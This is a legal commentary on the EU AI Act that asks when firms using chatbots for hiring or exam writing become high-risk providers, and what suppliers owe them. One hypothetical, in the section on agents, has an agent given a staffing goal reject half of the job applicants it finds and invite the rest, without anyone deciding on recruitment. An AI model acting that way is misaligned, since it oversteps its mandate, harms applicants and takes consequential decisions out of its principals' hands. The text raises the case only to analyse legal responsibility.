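Schnurr's second case is closer to how many offices use chatbots. A company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is connected closely enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. If a loose connection were enough, many deployers would become providers, which Schnurr considers contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation.

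Under the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission would classify a system by its intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. Recruitment is also a broad concept. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it can include generating job descriptions, as well as scoring CVs for a recruiter who makes the final decision.

The company's best argument is the exemption in Article 6(3). A system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves the result of a completed human activity, it detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review, or it performs a preparatory task. If the exemption applies, the assistant does not become high-risk, so point (c) does not make the company a provider.

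The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly. A preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. Indexing files, searching them and referring an official to the relevant law all qualify, but making a specific recommendation or evaluating the individual case does not. The exemption for procedural tasks covers sorting documents into fixed categories, but not scoring them or labelling them "useful" or "less useful".

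A summary that copies each applicant's degrees, employers and dates into a standard form therefore has a good claim to the exemption. A summary that includes only selected achievements has a weaker claim, because the recruiter may never learn about the others. A comparison that rates one candidate's experience above another's is an evaluation, so the exemption should not cover it.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, even if it performs only a preparatory task. The Act uses the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, under which profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Under the draft, sorting people by a simple characteristic such as age is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve prediction or judgement.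 Listing applicants' degrees probably isn't profiling either, but having the assistant judge which applicant would make the better manager is.

The people profiled can be recruiters as well as applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system compares hiring decisions with past patterns to find inconsistencies, which could fall under the third condition. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it loses the exemption.

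A company also cannot avoid classification by splitting the work between tools. Suppose one program turns CVs into a table and the assistant then scores the rows. The first step might be exempt on its own, but the Commission would assess the two together if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Law firms have read the draft as exempting few hiring tools. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* describes the exemption as limited, and Osborne Clarke warns that it may be narrower than many providers expect.

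The exemption also has a procedural gap. Before release, the provider has to document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. A supplier that excluded recruitment has no reason to do this, and an employer that relies on the exemption is arguing that it has not become the provider. The employer would be wise to write the assessment anyway. The draft lists four points to cover: the system's purpose, why that purpose falls within Annex III, which condition applies, and why there is no profiling.

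Gradual changes in use are a harder problem. HR staff may start with summaries in January and be asking for rankings by June without a manager's approval. Schnurr asks the Commission to address such changes in its guidance. A reasonable test would be whether the employer arranged the practice or knew about it and let it continue. An employer that forbids rankings and checks occasionally would then have a good defence against the claim that it changed the assistant's purpose, while one that hands out a ranking prompt at a training day would not.

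### Teachers who draft exams

Schnurr also describes a university whose teachers use a general chatbot to write assignments and exam questions from their course materials. The chatbot also produces sample solutions, which the teachers use to grade students' answers by hand. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, so Schnurr again regards the answer as uncertain.

The university has a better case than the HR department. Writing questions from course materials uses no student's personal data, so it involves no profiling. A sample solution is the same for every student and does not assess anyone's answer, so it resembles the general information that the Commission allows in preparatory work. The main risk is that a solution is wrong and every student who answered correctly could lose marks. If teachers check the solutions before use, such errors should have little influence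 on marks.

The position changes if a teacher pastes in students' answers and asks the chatbot to mark them. The chatbot is then evaluating learning outcomes, and the task would not become preparatory just because the teacher signed off on each mark.

### An agent that starts recruiting on its own

In Schnurr's last variant, the supplier adds the ability to plan and use other software, so the chatbot becomes an agent that can act on its own. When a company connects it to its internal systems, the agent may carry out tasks that contribute to a high-risk purpose, even though nobody deployed it for that. For example, a manager might ask an agent to make sure the warehouse is fully staffed by Friday. The agent finds a folder of job applications, rejects half and invites the rest to interviews.

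Point (c) assumes that a person or company has modified the intended purpose. Here the manager set a goal, the IT department granted access to the folder, and the supplier added the agent's new abilities, but none of them decided to use AI for recruitment. Schnurr thinks point (c) fits such cases poorly and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the supplier and the company whose systems the agent works in.

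Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions as a whole if together they serve "an intended high-risk purpose". This makes it harder to present the rejection of applicants as a series of harmless steps, although Freshfields, another law firm, notes a limited carve-out for components that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work. The guidelines help only partly, because the high-risk purpose must still be intended, and that intention is missing here.

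Paragraph 12 may identify the provider more clearly than point (c). If the supplier advertises an agent for any office task and does not exclude recruitment, it has released a high-risk system and is the provider. If it does exclude recruitment, the provider is more likely to be the company that gave the agent a staffing goal and access to the applications. Calling that a change of purpose stretches the text, because the company may not have foreseen what the agent would do. The argument for a change of purpose is stronger if the company finds out what the agent is doing and lets it continue. Until there is guidance, a company can reduce the risk by blocking general agents from accessing applicant files.

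### Retraining the underlying model

A company that adapts a chatbot may also retrain the general-purpose AI model inside it. This can make the company a model provider, whether or not it is also the provider of a high-risk system. Model providers have their own duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model has these duties only for its modification.

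Under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 on general-purpose AI models, as CERRE summarises them, anyone who modifies a model becomes a model provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most capable models). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations performed in training.

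If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold depends on the original model. It is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on past job applications. The figures in this example are invented. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments the model processes.

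- The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.
- The company uses 200,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 600 million tokens. This takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) = 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The fine-tuning uses less than 1/8,000 of the threshold compute and less than 1/1,000 of the lower fallback figure, so the company is very unlikely to become a model provider. But if it uses the result to rank applicants, it is still the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr's recruiting tool relies on a prompt template and uses no training compute. Conversely, a company that retrains a model on a huge scale for a translation service may become a model provider without having a high-risk system.

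Recital 97 of the Act offers some relief to companies that use their own models only internally. Schnurr notes that this relief applies only if the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are not affected, and the model does not have systemic risk. A model that ranks applicants would probably fail the second condition, even if only the HR department used it.

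The one-third test is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used for a modification, which can be a poor guide to its effect. A short round of fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards or introduce a bias against older applicants. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), propose combining a compute threshold with an examination of whether the modification creates or increases risks. Schnurr similarly suggests backing the criteria for substantial modifications with numerical thresholds where feasible. A combined test would catch more small but harmful changes, but a company could no longer determine whether it had become a provider from a single calculation.

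## What the original provider and its suppliers must hand over

In CERRE's example, a company built a recruiting tool on a licensed chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's supplier relies on a general-purpose AI model from a separate developer. The company can test its own prompts and check the rankings for bias, but it needs information from both suppliers to show that the tool complies with the Act.

Article 25 gives the company two ways to get that information. Paragraph 2 requires the initial provider to help the new one. Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs. The chatbot supplier may fall under both paragraphs, but the model developer falls only under paragraph 4 because it released a model, not an AI system.

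### The duty to cooperate, before and after July 2026

Under Article 25(2), the initial provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" but must cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2024 wording required it to give necessary information, "reasonably expected technical access" and other assistance, especially with the conformity assessment. The amended wording, which EUR-Lex reproduces from the Official Journal, keeps those general terms and adds a list.

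The list came from the European Parliament, where a committee report proposed rewriting Article 25(2). The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not change that provision.

| Matter | 2024 wording | Committee's proposal | Wording since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must help | The initial provider | The initial provider, and providers of general-purpose models built into high-risk systems | The initial provider |
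| Documents | No specific mention | Technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16 | The same, where relevant |
| Weaknesses | No specific mention | Known limitations and failure modes that could affect high-risk uses | Known limitations and failure modes, where relevant |
| Access | "Reasonably expected" technical access | Also reasonable access for testing and validation | Also targeted access, including for testing and validation, where relevant |
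| Duty that falls away if the initial provider rules out high-risk use | Handing over documentation | Handing over documentation | Cooperating and handing over documentation |

The amending regulation's recitals do not explain the change. A likely source is a proposal in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Two of the four items on its list, on failure modes and on access for testing, reappear almost word for word in the committee report, though the link is only inferred from this wording. The full Parliament adopted its amendments to the Omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*), but that vote is weak evidence of support for this one change.

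The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Hacker and colleagues argue that a small firm that builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model carries full legal responsibility but cannot make the model's developer cooperate. They wanted paragraph 2 to cover model developers unless those developers had prohibited high-risk use. The committee report adopted the idea, but the final text dropped it. The recruiting company can therefore demand help under paragraph 2 from the chatbot supplier but not from the model developer, even if only the developer knows the answer. The gap matters less when one company makes both the model and the chatbot.

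For the recruiting company, a known limitation might be a tendency to overlook CVs late in a long batch. The supplier must disclose such a fault if it knows about it, but the word "known" suggests that it does not have to search for faults. Technical access could mean a test account fixed to one version of the chatbot. The company could then submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Hacker and colleagues also wanted a recital to confirm a right to run chosen inputs on the original model, so a company could show whether a harmful output came from the model or from its own changes. The final text provides for testing but has no such recital.

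The item on documentation is harder to apply. The vendor of a tool that was high-risk from the start already has detailed technical documentation from its own conformity assessment, but a chatbot supplier that never had a high-risk system did not have to write anything to that standard. "Making available" suggests handing over existing documents, but these may not be "sufficient to assess compliance". On the wording alone, the supplier probably has to answer specific questions under its general duty to provide necessary information, but does not have to write a complete high-risk file. The company could use the same general duty to ask about training data and bias, an item in the study that the Act's list omits.

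### When the supplier has ruled out high-risk use

The initial provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not become high-risk. A chatbot supplier with no interest in high-risk markets has little reason to omit this exclusion, especially as stating it consistently also helps keep the chatbot itself out of the high-risk category. A recruiting company that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider and must assess the tool without the supplier's help. The 2026 list may therefore be least useful to companies that repurpose a chatbot, although they often know less about the system than other companies do.

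The Act does not prescribe a form for the statement. CERRE asks the Commission to clarify where it should appear and whether the supplier also needs technical safeguards to back it up. The wording requires only a clear specification, so blocking software does not seem to be a condition. Three invented clauses show where the difficulty lies:

- "Customers may not use the assistant to rank job applicants or for any other high-risk purpose under Article 6 of the AI Act." This should be clear enough, provided that the supplier's advertising does not contradict it.
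- "Customers must comply with all applicable laws." This should not be enough, because ranking applicants with AI is lawful if the provider meets its duties.
- "A person must review every hiring decision." This accepts the high-risk use and attaches a condition to it, so it probably has the opposite effect.

The timing of the statement could also matter, because a supplier can change its online terms quickly, perhaps after a customer has asked for documents. The phrase "has clearly specified" suggests that the supplier must make the statement before the customer becomes the provider, although this reading too is based only on the text.

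The vendor of a tool that is already high-risk probably cannot use the same exception, because such a tool cannot be changed into a high-risk system. A vendor that sells an applicant-ranking tool would therefore have to help a staffing firm that rebrands it or a retailer that retrains it. The vendor could reply that the Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, so the retailer has changed the tool into a second high-risk system. That argument is strained, and it would let every vendor avoid cooperating by adding one sentence to its contract. But no guidance or court has settled the point yet.

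The exception also begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and paragraph 2 contains both the initial provider's release and its duty to cooperate. Read literally, the exception would remove both for a supplier that prohibits high-risk use. It would make little sense for that supplier to remain a provider of the repurposed chatbot alongside the recruiting company when a supplier that had prohibited nothing would be released. The rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, and Recital 86 of the Act also links an express exclusion to the duty to cooperate. The better reading is that the supplier is free of the duty and also ceases to be the provider, but a clearer amendment would have limited the exception to the duty.

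### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) covers a wider group than paragraph 2. It applies to anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process that a high-risk system uses or integrates. The supplier and the provider must specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, which mainly confirmed what the paragraph already implied, because its open-source exception singled out general-purpose models.

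Under that exception, suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence need no agreement. A free program that extracts text from PDF files qualifies, but an openly released general-purpose model does not. The amendment may have made it unclear whether the exception covers smaller models, such as an open-source model that only recognises job titles, because the main rule now lists "AI model" separately from "components" but the exception does not. The smaller model should still be exempt, since there would be no reason to exclude general-purpose models if the exception covered no models at all.

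*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the CERRE paper on modifications, sets out what a provider might ask its suppliers for. For the recruiting tool, the main items would be:

| Provider's duty | What the company might ask for |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks already identified, measures taken and the scope of testing |
| Data governance (Article 10) | The type of training data, known gaps and results of bias checks |
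| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Which logs the chatbot generates, and access to them if rankings look wrong |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | How much performance varies, and what makes it worse |
| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Updates, newly discovered flaws and serious incidents at other customers |

According to Schnurr, a supplier may refuse a request for anything the provider does not need to meet a specific duty under the Act. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it. The provider would be justified in asking detailed questions about the chatbot that scores applicants, but few about the service that stores the finished shortlists. Schnurr admits that an input's effect on risk may be difficult to measure, and asks for guidance.

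In a longer supply chain, the recruiting company seems to need an agreement with the model developer as well as the chatbot supplier, because Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers. But the company may have no contact with the developer or may not even know who it is. Schnurr therefore prefers a chain in which the company contracts with the chatbot supplier, and the chatbot supplier gets information from the developer. This is more practical, but the Act does not clearly oblige the developer to answer the chatbot supplier, so the chain works only if the contract between them requires the developer to do so.

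Paragraph 4 is even harder to apply to an agent that calls outside services while it runs. The agent might use a search engine to check an applicant's former employer, and the search company would not know that it was contributing to a hiring decision. The open-source exception does not cover the service merely because it is free to use. Schnurr would limit paragraph 4 to suppliers that contract directly with the provider for the high-risk system. That would exempt the search company, but it could also exempt a developer that posts a general-purpose model online for anyone to download. The legislature expressly kept such models within paragraph 4, so Schnurr's limit may be too narrow.

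The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, free of charge. In June 2026 Schnurr was still recommending what they might contain, and the July 2026 consolidated Act on the AI Act Service Desk still describes them as optional. The provision on model terms mentions only tools, services, components and processes. It omits AI systems and models, which are the inputs the recruiting company has the most questions about.

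### Released under one paragraph, bound under the other

Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. If the chatbot supplier rules out recruitment in its terms, it owes the company no cooperation under paragraph 2. But it has supplied an AI system used in a high-risk tool, so paragraph 4 seems to require a written agreement.

Schnurr would let suppliers exclude high-risk use under paragraph 4 as well, to protect their freedom to conduct a business and to keep high-risk duties from spreading through the market for ordinary digital services. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and has knowingly accepted that use, for example by marketing its product for recruitment.

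This is a sensible rule, but the text gives it limited support. The legislature rewrote both paragraphs in 2026 and left the exception in only one, which suggests the difference is deliberate. But under a strict reading, the exception in paragraph 2 would have little effect whenever a customer builds a chatbot into a recruiting tool, and a supplier would be in breach because a customer secretly ignored its terms. At a minimum, a supplier that has prohibited the use and does not know about it should not be liable for failing to sign an agreement. A supplier that learns of the use and keeps taking the customer's money is in a weaker position.

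### Trade secrets and changes nobody reports

Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. This is odd because paragraph 4 requires disclosure, while paragraph 3 covers product manufacturers and requires none. The wording may be a drafting error, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. Suppliers under paragraph 4 can still point to Recital 88, under which sharing information should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets.

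Confidentiality should not let a supplier refuse all help, because the duty to cooperate would then be worthless. The chatbot supplier could keep its source code and model weights (the learned numbers inside the model) secret but disclose the results of its bias tests under a confidentiality agreement. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check more sensitive material and report to the provider. Sending that material to a public authority instead would go beyond paragraph 4, which is about helping the provider directly.

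A supplier also cannot help a new provider if it does not know that a customer has become one. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the initial provider. A retailer could retrain the applicant-ranking tool and become its provider while the vendor still treats the retailer as an ordinary customer. The new provider has to register the system in the EU database, but a supplier with thousands of customers is unlikely to discover the change that way. It is also unclear whether suppliers must monitor what customers do with their systems. A contract can require the customer to notify the supplier before it retrains the tool or puts it to a new use.

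### Fines, and the help they may not secure

A refusal to cooperate can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added paragraphs 2 and 4 of Article 25 to Article 99(4), which sets the fines for most breaches of the high-risk rules and did not previously list Article 25. Hacker and colleagues had also proposed adding paragraph 3. For a supplier with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, as do somewhat larger "small mid-caps" since the amendment. For a supplier in one of these groups with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is €600,000.

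The new entry covers "obligations of providers and operators". The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A firm that only sells training data is none of these, so on a strict reading it must sign an agreement under paragraph 4 but cannot be fined under this entry for refusing. The model developer is less likely to avoid a fine, because the Act's definition of a provider includes providers of general-purpose models.

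The effect of the fine for breaching paragraph 4 is also uncertain. Hacker and colleagues argue that the paragraph requires only an agreement, so a supplier that signs one and then withholds the information has only broken a contract. A small company would have to sue, perhaps abroad. On Schnurr's stricter reading, the parties can choose how to cooperate, but their arrangement must enable the provider to comply. An agreement that promises nothing useful would then breach the Act from the start. It is less clear whether a supplier would breach the Act by signing a useful agreement and later ignoring it.

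Hacker and colleagues also propose a way to help resolve disputes about who caused the harm. Developers could voluntarily deposit the original version of a general-purpose model in a repository, where a company that had modified it could test whether the original caused the same harm. Courts would presume that any developer that had not deposited its model was at fault, unless it proved otherwise. This would give small companies a way to defend themselves, but the presumption would put heavy pressure on developers to join a nominally voluntary scheme. The Omnibus did not adopt the proposal.

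The AI Office has stronger powers. It generally supervises AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. It can also order a company to comply, which helps a business waiting for documents more than a fine would. It can back the order with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies, or about €274,000 a day for the supplier with €2 billion in annual turnover.

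The AI Office would supervise the chatbot if its supplier had also developed the model, but a national authority would supervise the recruiting tool that another company built on it. The Act does not make clear which authority would decide a dispute over documents for the tool. The company can complain to the authorities, but it needs the documents before it can finish its conformity assessment and start using the tool. It would do better to agree with the supplier on a list of documents and delivery dates before buying the licence.
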